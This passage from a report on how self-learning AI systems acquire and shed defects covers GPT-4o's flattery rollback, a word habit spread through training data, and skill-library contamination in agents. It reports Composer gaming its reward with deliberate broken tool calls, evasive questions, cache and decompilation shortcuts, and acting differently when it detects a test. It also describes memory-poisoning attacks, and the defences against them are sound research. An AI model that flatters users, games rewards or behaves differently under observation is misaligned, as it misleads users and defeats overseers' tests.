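- **Tuesday 29 April:** Altman announces that free users have the old version back and paying users will follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

The new system prompt served as a hot-fix that OpenAI could change within hours, but the company later acknowledged that instructions affect a model less than further training does. The change also complicated outsiders' attempts to find the cause. Fortune reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and looked for the cause in the differences. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt to suppress the flattery, so the two versions would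 have differed whether or not the old wording had caused it.

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left some of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, a March update called GG, was one of those Altman had described as too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. An engineer faces the same choice when restoring last week's router would erase what it has since learned about music.

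### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The fuller account of 2 May added changes to how the company approves releases. OpenAI said it would formally consider false statements, deception and problems with personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It would also take testers' impressions more seriously, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

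The lasting fix for flattery came with a new model in August 2025, over three months after the rollback. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies in realistic conversations for flattery and used the scores as a reward during training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the model that replaced it as ChatGPT's fast default scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early live tests, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

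The live figures are stronger evidence than the offline scores because they come from real conversations. But OpenAI doesn't say how common flattery was before the change, or whether the measurement was independent of the score used in training. If the same scorer was used for both and it misses subtle flattery, training would leave that flattery in place and the measurement wouldn't detect it.

OpenAI has since published safety results for several smaller updates. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covered a change to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In August 2026, the company announced an update to GPT-5.6 and included figures for factual errors. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, includes a section on performance in cases that users had flagged, which suggests that OpenAI now uses complaints to test its models.

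Three weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on a set of health questions, from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder set, and from 51.73 to 48.68 on a mental-health test. The standard error for the new version was about 0.97, so the drop on the mental-health test is probably real.

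OpenAI kept its promise to explain an update's limitations, since it included the lower scores in its own report. But its promise about blocking releases may require little. OpenAI had listed false statements as a possible reason to block a release, yet it released this update even though they had become more common on every measure. It may have judged the loss acceptable, as Amazon did when it released a router with a lower estimated reward than its predecessor. That judgment is hard to check because, as Infobae notes, OpenAI published no comparison showing how much flattery had fallen.

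Commercial pressure also works against a lasting remedy. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The A/B tests that favoured HH had used a similar measure. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, as TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) mentions, over the objections of users who were attached to it.

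### A habit that spread through training data

OpenAI took much longer to trace the goblin habit that it suppressed with an instruction in Codex. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff started checking for verbal habits. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but didn't consider this alarming at the time. It identified the cause only after GPT-5.4, when use of the word rose again.

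One clue to the cause was that goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for responses that mentioned the creatures.

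In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins dropped. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had rewarded these mentions only in nerdy responses, but during training they also increased in other responses, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as examples for further training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5.

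Deleting a bad rewrite from Alexa's table while the logs that produced it remain leaves the same problem. Withdrawing the feature stopped most of the visible errors, but for a lasting correction OpenAI also had to remove the reward and filter the training data.

### How Composer learned to avoid penalties

Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Before each release, it runs a set of tests to check for significant declines. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this approach increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Jackson and colleagues describe two ways the model learned to avoid bad scores.

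Cursor's coding model, Composer, uses tool calls to read files and run programs. If a call was invalid, Cursor left that example out of training. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures would not count against it.

Suppose, for illustration, that success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1. On a task that Composer gets right one time in five, a proper attempt gets an average reward of −0.6. An example that Cursor discards has no effect on training, much like a reward of zero in Amazon's loss. Training therefore makes proper attempts less likely on such tasks and other responses, including broken calls, more likely. On a task that Composer gets right four times in five, a proper attempt averages 0.6, so training doesn't discourage it.

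Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in training and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call now earns −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying. This corrected the faulty reward, which restoring an earlier version would have left in place. With a new version every few hours, Composer would probably have learned to make broken calls again.

The other habit was responding to risky requests with a question. Composer learned to do this because part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't penalise every question, since asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But the reward had a flaw that favoured asking no matter how often the model did it. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

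Cursor noticed this by monitoring the model and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. It doesn't give the new formula or say how many of the remaining questions are useful. Even with a stable editing rate, the model could still ask needless questions about clear requests and make rash edits on ambiguous ones. Someone would have to judge a sample of its questions and edits to find out.

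Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to discover in live training than in simulated training, because real users want working code and won't be satisfied by a model that merely scores well. They add that this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. Ratings from real users can fail that condition, as they did with GPT-4o, where they rewarded the defect.

### Correcting the step that went wrong

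Cursor's later report, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes a more precise way to correct a bad tool call. Cursor released this version on 18 May 2026 (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). A coding task can involve hundreds of calls, and if one of them is to a tool that doesn't exist, the model may recover and still finish the task. A single score for the whole task then hardly reflects the error.

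Cursor now inserts a short hint at the point where the error happened, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint, the model gives the wrong call a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. For that step only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. Like Amazon's progression samples, this method trains the model on what it should have done instead of just scoring the result. It depends on a good hint, and Cursor gives no figures for how much it reduced such errors.

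The same report describes new tricks that Composer used in training. Cursor creates some training tasks by deleting a feature from a program and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents but doesn't describe how it corrected them.

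Such tricks can also make pre-release tests less reliable. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is simulated and then behaves differently. A model with a defect that appears only with real users could therefore pass every simulated test.

### How the responses compare

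| Behaviour | Time until the operator noticed | First remedy | Lasting remedy | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's help topics solved fewer problems | Not published | None reported | Survey answers count for more than clicks | Product team, based on A/B tests |
| GPT-4o flattered users | About two days after full release | New system prompt, then rollback | Flattery score in GPT-5's training | OpenAI, despite testers' doubts |
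| OpenAI's models mentioned goblins | First noticed in November 2025; cause found about four months later | Personality withdrawn; instruction in Codex | Reward removed and training data filtered | Not published |
| Composer broke tool calls | Not published | Broken calls count as failures | The same change | Not published |
| Composer asked needless questions | Not published | New reward for editing | The same change | Not published |

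OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly because it affected so many conversations and people shared examples. Someone who gets excessive praise once may enjoy it, but the pattern is obvious when hundreds of people post theirs. A defect confined to lamp requests would not get that reaction. The goblins were just as public, but a single one looked harmless, so OpenAI had less reason to investigate.

Releasing updates faster doesn't necessarily mean finding defects faster. Composer's tendency to ask questions could have grown over many versions, with each increase too small to fail a test against the previous version. Cursor noticed the change by tracking the editing rate over time. Microsoft's permanent comparison group served the same purpose and also showed what customers would have experienced without the learned policy.

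The operators also differed in how much they undid. OpenAI restored an earlier version of the whole model because it had one ready and users were complaining loudly. Cursor changed the reward and kept training, which preserves everything else the model has learned but leaves users with the defect until training corrects it. For a harmful defect, an operator could restore an old version, then change the reward before resuming training.

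Preset release conditions might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because it did well on the measurements they would have used. The evidence against it was the opinion of a few testers. OpenAI's promise to let such opinions block a release addresses this weakness, but outsiders see only the releases that went ahead. The company would have to publish cases in which testers stopped an update to show that the rule has any effect.

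### What these accounts can't establish

None of the companies publishes an experiment that isolates the cause of its failure. OpenAI called its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It could have tested this by retraining the model without the ratings and comparing the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the more definite conclusion that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but this also came from the company's own review.

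The evidence about the goblins is better, because OpenAI measured which reward favoured them. But it removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time, so we can't tell from its results whether either step alone would have been enough. Other operators would want to know this, since filtering alone often works poorly in the experiments on language models.

Companies also choose which failures to describe. Cursor published two habits it had already corrected, in an article about the benefits of its training method. Microsoft's summary put the best result for problem resolution beside the best result for requests for a human, although they came from different experiments. These choices don't make the reported facts wrong, but readers can't calculate from such accounts how often self-learning systems pick up defects, or what share of those defects operators find.

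The amount of harm is also uncertain. OpenAI hasn't said how many people acted on bad advice from the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They don't attribute these cases to HH, which was live for only a few days. GG, the default before and after it, also flattered users. A rollback makes the harm harder to study because no users remain on the faulty version to compare with everyone else.

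Researchers are starting to develop better tools for finding causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more common. An operator that measured those pressures while training a model could directly check an explanation like OpenAI's, instead of reconstructing it after users complain.

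## Laboratory experiments with agents that store what they learn as text

Isolating the cause of a failure like GPT-4o's flattery would require retraining a large model several times. Such experiments take less computation on agents that store what they learn as text, because researchers can copy the whole store, delete one entry and repeat the same tasks without changing the model's weights. They can also test whether deleting a bad entry still helps after the agent has used it to write new ones.

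### How one bad instruction leads to others

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, describe how an agent usually builds up written skills, the plain-language instructions it saves for later runs. The agent attempts a batch of tasks with all its existing skills in view. A language model then reads the records of those attempts and writes new skills, each with a name, a condition for using it and some advice. The agent adds them to its pool and starts the next round. If *M* is the pool and *S* the set of new skills, then after round *r*

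*M*ᵣ = *M*ᵣ₋₁ ∪ *S*ᵣ

The model also receives the old pool as input when it writes *S*ᵣ, so it can carry a mistake from an old skill into a new one. Suppose a home assistant has written the skill "When someone says 'turn off', stop whatever is playing". In the next round it writes a bedtime routine, "Stop whatever is playing, then tell the user that everything is off". If an engineer deletes the first skill, the second remains and repeats the mistake about the lamp, though it doesn't mention the first skill. Rows in Alexa's rewrite table aren't derived from one another in this way.

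Shang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, measure the effect of a set of skills *A* on a task τ by how much the success rate *R* changes when they add the set to the pool:

*g*(*A*, τ) = *R*(*M* ∪ *A*, τ) − *R*(*M*, τ)

They distinguish two ways for skills to do damage:

- **Individual contamination:** one skill lowers the success rate by itself, so *g*({*s*}, τ) < 0.
- **Combinatorial contamination:** two skills do no harm separately but lower the success rate together, so *g*({*a*}, τ) ≥ 0 and *g*({*b*}, τ) ≥ 0, but *g*({*a*, *b*}, τ) < 0.

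For example, one skill might require the assistant to ask for confirmation before switching any device on or off, and another might forbid it from interrupting music with a question. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but an assistant that follows both can't turn off a lamp while music is playing.

### Five rounds on Terminal-Bench

Shang and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer and a program checks the result. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted the same 50 tasks three times each. The researchers set aside another 14 tasks for testing new skills and 25 for a final check.

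One version of the agent kept every skill it wrote, while the other kept only new skills that passed a series of tests. The agent succeeded 46% of the time with just three general skills that the researchers had written by hand.

| Round | Skills kept without tests | Success | Skills kept after tests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
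| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without tests, success rose to 62% and then fell to 50%, only slightly higher than after the first round. On the 17 hardest tasks, success ended at 35%, the same as with the three handwritten skills.

The fall from 62% to 50% is a difference of six tasks out of 50. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74% at the peak and from 37% to 63% at the end, so chance could explain the fall. The final gap of 22 points between the two versions is harder to attribute to chance.

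Shang and colleagues argue that 50 tasks couldn't produce two such different curves by chance, but this is too strong a claim for the curve that rises and then falls. If the five scores were just noise, they would rise to a single peak and then fall about 12% of the time. They would rise in every round, as they did in the version with tests, less than 1% of the time.

Even the position of the peak is uncertain. The published success rates for easy, medium and hard tasks imply overall rates of about 62% in round two and 60% in round three, the reverse of the published totals. The difference is only one task and doesn't affect the later fall.

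A large pool could also lower success even if none of its skills were defective. The agent has every skill in view on every task, and 179 of them may distract it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in simulated customer service. The agent succeeded in 83.6% of attempts when the surrounding software supplied the one relevant skill just as the agent was about to change an order. When the model instead had the whole library of only ten skills in view on every turn, success fell to 65.6%, below the 82.0% it achieved with no skills.

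Shang and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by adding 74 correct but irrelevant skills to the round-three pool. If success had fallen just as far, the cause would have been the pool's size rather than its defects.

### What deletion recovered

After round five, the researchers deleted eight skills identified as harmful sources. They then tried also deleting the descendants of those skills.

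| Pool | Success | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Round five, unchanged | 50.0% | – |
| Eight sources deleted | 51.7% | 1.7 |
| Sources and their descendants deleted | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| Round three, for comparison | 62.3% | 12.3 |

One of the harmful skills was about conflicts in Git, which tracks versions of code. The agent wrote it in round three and, in round four, derived two more from it about merging and rebasing, two ways to combine separate lines of work. The researchers deleted the original skill, but the two derived from it remained, and the agent failed four of the seven Git tasks among the 25 reserved for the final check. Judging how much the remaining skills contributed to these failures would also require knowing how many of the seven tasks the agent failed without them.

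Deleting the descendants was an idealised test, because it required knowing which skills had influenced which. Shang and colleagues point out that existing skill libraries don't record what the agent could see when it wrote each skill. The gains were also small in absolute terms, as deleting the sources recovered less than one task out of 50, and deleting the descendants too recovered about three.

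### Is the damage irreversible?

Deleting the skills added after an earlier round would restore that round's pool, although Shang and colleagues call contamination "structurally irreversible" and conclude that no later operation can restore the earlier state. Under their formula for the pool, each round adds skills and changes none of the old ones, so all 105 skills from round three are still among the 179 in round five. Deleting the other 74 would recreate the pool that scored 62%. The model's weights never changed, so the agent should perform as it did before, apart from chance variation.

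The 5.6 points still lost after the descendants were deleted are therefore recoverable. The loss may be due to bad skills unrelated to the eight sources, good skills that were also deleted, or chance.

The formal argument for irreversibility also has a gap. The paper claims that if at least one descendant inherited the flaw, deleting a source with all its descendants must work better than deleting the source alone. This doesn't follow, because a descendant can inherit a flaw and still do more good than harm, and its siblings may have no flaw at all. The paper also defines a descendant as any skill written while the agent could see the source, and the agent could always see the whole pool. Taken literally, this definition makes every skill from rounds two to five a descendant of each skill from round one.

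The experiment suggests that searching for bad skills one at a time recovers little. An operator that saves a copy of the pool after every round can more simply restore the round-three copy, without knowing which later skills are bad. Doing so discards all 74 skills added after that round, including any good ones.

However, restoring the copy might not be enough. The faulty Git skill dates from round three, so the copy would contain it, and the agent could derive the same two bad skills again. Engineers would need to restore the copy and delete the known sources from it before letting the agent continue learning. Shang and colleagues didn't include this combination in their comparison.

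*MemSkill* makes restoring a saved copy part of the learning process. Every 100 training steps, a language model reviews recent failures and makes at most three changes to the skills, which in this system tell the agent how to store and revise its memories. The system keeps a copy of the best set of skills so far and returns to it if a change lowers performance, which loses little because each review makes so few changes. It stops after repeated changes without improvement.

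In this system, restoring the text may not fully reverse a bad change. A small trained network chooses which skills to use, and restoring the skills doesn't by itself undo what the network learned while the change was live. Rollback also depends on overall performance, so a rare defect wouldn't trigger it.

### Testing a skill before the agent can use it

Even if contamination is reversible, preventing it may work better. The version with tests reached 72%, which is 10 points above the best round of the version without them. A new skill had to pass four tests:

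1. **Format:** a program checks that the skill has all the required fields.
2. **Replay:** the agent attempts the 14 reserved tasks with and without the skill. The skill passes if the success rate is no lower with it.
3. **Review:** a language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.
4. **Joint selection:** starting with an empty set, the system adds whichever skill most improves success on the 14 tasks, averaged over three attempts at each. It repeats this until no remaining skill helps.

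Neither the agent nor the model that writes new skills can see a skill that hasn't passed testing, so no new skills can be derived from it. The researchers also switched off one test at a time.

| Tests in use | Success after round five | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No replay | 62% | 45 |
| No review | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |

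Replay helped most, with a gain of five tasks out of 50. Joint selection added four, which is the paper's best evidence of combinatorial contamination, because all 58 skills in the version without joint selection had passed the individual tests. Shang and colleagues conclude that none of the tests can replace another. That may be right, but the format check added only one task and the review two, and these gains are too small to support the conclusion.

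In joint selection, one extra success in 42 attempts on the 14 reserved tasks is enough to admit a skill. The system reuses the same tasks every round, so some skills will get in by luck. Replay and joint selection both compare averages, so a skill that helps with two tasks and ruins a third can pass.

The agent is a language model, so replaying a task uses tokens (pieces of words). In the main experiment, it used at least 0.77 million tokens per attempt. At that rate, trying one new skill on 14 tasks takes more than 10 million tokens. Shang and colleagues nevertheless describe the tests as cheap, because only the review needs a separate call to a language model.

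The 72% is also optimistic, because the agent wrote its skills while working on the same 50 tasks. On the 25 tasks kept for the final check, the skills that had passed raised success from 32% to 44%, or from 8 tasks to 11. Four other language models given the same skills each improved by two to four tasks. The paper has no result for the untested pool on these 25 tasks, so it doesn't show whether contamination would have lowered success on new tasks.

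### When a gate rejects good repairs

Strict tests can block repairs as well as defects. The agent in Yu and colleagues' main experiments handles returns, exchanges and cancellations for simulated customers of an online shop. After each round, a second AI agent reads the records of failed conversations, decides which part of the memory caused the failures and proposes a repair.

The researchers divided 114 tasks into three groups in advance: 16 to supply the failures to learn from, 12 to decide whether to accept a repair, and 86 to measure the results afterwards. To be accepted, a repair had to fix the failures it targeted without making results worse on the 12 tasks. In one series of experiments, the first two repairs were rejected.

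| Repair | Success on targeted failures | Change on the 12 test tasks (95% interval) | Change on the 86 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 21% to 39% | −2.1 points (−10.4 to +6.2) | +9.0 points |
| Round two | 21% to 57% | +6.2 points (−8.3 to +22.9) | +11.9 points |

Both repairs helped with the failures they targeted and later turned out to help on the new tasks too. The gate rejected them because 12 tasks were too few to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Across all the experiments, the gate rejected 18 repairs, and in every case the result on the test tasks was compatible with no effect.

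In another series, the researchers recorded the gate's decisions but didn't enforce them. The gate would have rejected two of the three repairs. All three resulting versions of the memory scored 14.5 to 18 points higher on the new tasks than the starting version.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the gate errs on the side of caution, but it may also have accepted a harmful change. In the series where it accepted repairs, success on the new tasks reached 71.5% after the second repair and fell to 63.4% by the final version. Some of that drop could be chance, since two runs with the same memory can differ by about 7 points. Still, an operator who had saved the earlier version would have had good reason to restore it.

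They also report that accepted repairs broke 4 of 42 tasks (9.5%) that the agent had previously solved on every attempt. When they reran the agent with its memory unchanged, 25.9% of such tasks broke. This comparison makes the repairs look better than they are, because the gate had accepted them partly for doing well on these same tasks.

A gate that requires proof of overall benefit would also block a repair that affects only the request "turn off the lamp", however well it worked. Amazon's release test, which replays the saved request, suits such a repair better. An operator could accept a repair that fixes the reported failure and shows no clear harm elsewhere, and keep the previous version in case harm appears later.

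*MemScope* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which repairs the code that stores and retrieves an agent's memories, accepts repairs much more readily. A repair goes live after quick checks, such as whether the code is valid and still works with the existing memories. The system then records which failures the repair fixed and which successes it broke, and consults this record before the next repair. On unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulation, the repaired code raised the success rate from 50.75% to 71.64%. But if a live assistant were repaired this way, its users would be the ones to discover any bad repair that passed the checks.

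A change can also look harmless because the agent never uses it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, one memory had a broken connection to the agent, which didn't use it on any of the 86 new tasks. That memory's score was statistically no different from that of the starting memory, which contained no skills. A test that counts only successes can't distinguish a harmless skill from a harmful one that no request has triggered yet, so engineers also need to check that the agent used the skill during the test.

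### Memories that do harm

The bad skills in these experiments made the agent fail at its task, but other stored text can make an agent do something dangerous. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in October, describes several experiments of this kind.

SkillMisevo-Bench gives agents a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks to learn from, then starts a fresh session to see what carries over. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 stored unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a fresh session. In two of the combinations, attacks in fresh sessions succeeded 16.0% of the time with no malicious tasks in the learning phase, 35.3% with three and 41.3% with nine. The malicious tasks therefore increased the harm but weren't its only source.

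The same team built a correction called SafeEvolve, which rewrites or deletes unsafe instructions as the agent stores them and retires skills that later lead to harm. It lowered the success rate of attacks in fresh sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. With SafeEvolve, the success rate on ordinary tasks hardly changed during learning (58.0%, down from 58.4%) but fell from 53.3% to 40.7% in later sessions. The correction evidently removed useful knowledge along with harmful knowledge, and a test limited to the learning phase would have missed the drop.

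In another experiment, EVOMAL, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a library used by coding agents. Depending on the model, the agents wrote 31 to 64 descendants, new skills that reproduced the malicious pattern. The agents stored such a copy in 20% to 42% of tasks. A warning at the moment of writing reduced this to 1.8% or less, but it also reduced the copying of harmless helper code by up to 11.7 points.

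Deleting a record may not help once an agent has distilled it into a skill. In SkillJack, attackers planted instructions in the records an agent learned from. After the researchers deleted those records, 80% of the attacks that had worked through the resulting skills still succeeded. The skills were also harder to recognise as malicious than the records. In one system tested, safety checks flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills distilled from them. A language model that reviews only the finished skill, as in Shang and colleagues' third test, could therefore miss an attack it would have caught in the original record.

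### Recording where a memory came from

If an agent recorded which sources it used to create each skill, engineers could find the skills derived from a defective one without guessing. A list of everything the agent had in view would be too broad if it always reads its entire pool of skills. An agent that retrieves only a few relevant skills would leave a shorter, more useful list.

A memory also needs to record where an instruction came from. "Turn off the alarm tonight" might come from the owner, a guest or a web page that the assistant read aloud. If the assistant stores only the instruction, it may later treat all three sources alike. Chen and colleagues describe AuthMem-Bench, which tests whether agents make this mistake. Stating the source in the memory's text reduced unauthorised actions but didn't eliminate them. Separate labels for the source's authority worked better, reducing unauthorised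 actions from 16.9% to zero in 350 pairs of test cases, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%.

Records can also help diagnose faults. Yu and colleagues deliberately broke one part of an agent's memory and asked a language model to identify which part. There were three possible answers, so always giving the same one would have been right a third of the time. The model was right 13.0% of the time when it was told only whether the task had succeeded, and 37.0% when it could read the conversation. Accuracy rose to 64.8% when it also had a record of which skills the agent had received and what the agent believed it had finished. The improvement was greatest for faults that leave no trace in the conversation, such as a skill the agent should have received but didn't. The experiment was small, with nine faults of each kind.

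Complete records wouldn't prove that a repair had worked. Chen and colleagues found many methods for blocking a bad memory at the moment of use, but little evidence about repairing the summaries, copies and skills derived from it. They argue that engineers should claim recovery only for the derived items they have found and tested. They also propose repeating the tests after the repaired agent has continued learning, because the fault may return from an item that nobody checked.

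### How far coding results apply to conversation

Admission tests work best where a program can check the result, as Terminal-Bench does for coding. A voice assistant often has only its reward signal, so testing a skill by replaying it is no more reliable than that signal.

Some conversations can be checked in a similar way. In the simulated shop, an attempt counts as a success only if the order database ends up correct, whatever the customer and the agent agreed. With no added memory, the agent made no change in 42% of the conversations that required one. An assistant could apply the same check to a lamp that reports whether it is on, but not to a request for advice.

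Contamination may do less harm on short requests. Shang and colleagues also tried their two final skill pools on 200 tasks that each require translating one sentence into one command. The agent scored 57.5% with the three handwritten skills, 65.5% with the 179 untested ones and 69.0% with the 37 that had passed the tests. The untested pool was still clearly useful here, although it had lost most of its benefit on long tasks. A request such as "Turn off the lamp" is closer to these tasks than to an hour of programming, though assistants increasingly take on longer jobs.

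The similarity of the requests also matters. Yu and colleagues ran their repair process 13 times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the gate never accepted a repair. They attribute this to the tasks having too little in common. In the shop, lessons from 16 failed tasks improved results on 86 others. Shang and colleagues reported large gains on Terminal-Bench, but mostly on the tasks that had supplied the skills. Customer service repeats the same few procedures, so a good skill helps more often there, and a bad one would presumably do damage more often too.

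A conversational agent may also store a user's mistaken opinion as a fact, a problem that coding agents mostly don't have. Chen and colleagues report on a test called PASB, in which twelve models talked with a user for five turns and chose what to remember. The researchers then cleared the conversation and asked neutral questions. The models gave in to the user's earlier claim, or failed in a similar way, in 71.9% of cases where they had stored something and in 45.0% where they hadn't. The 27-point gap isn't necessarily the effect of memory, because the models chose when to store and may have stored the more persuasive claims. A replay on coding tasks would not reveal a mistaken opinion stored in memory, because none of the tasks would test for it.

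Finally, the same language model played both the customer and the agent in Yu and colleagues' shop. Real customers are less predictable, and some will hang up before the agent can use its new skill.
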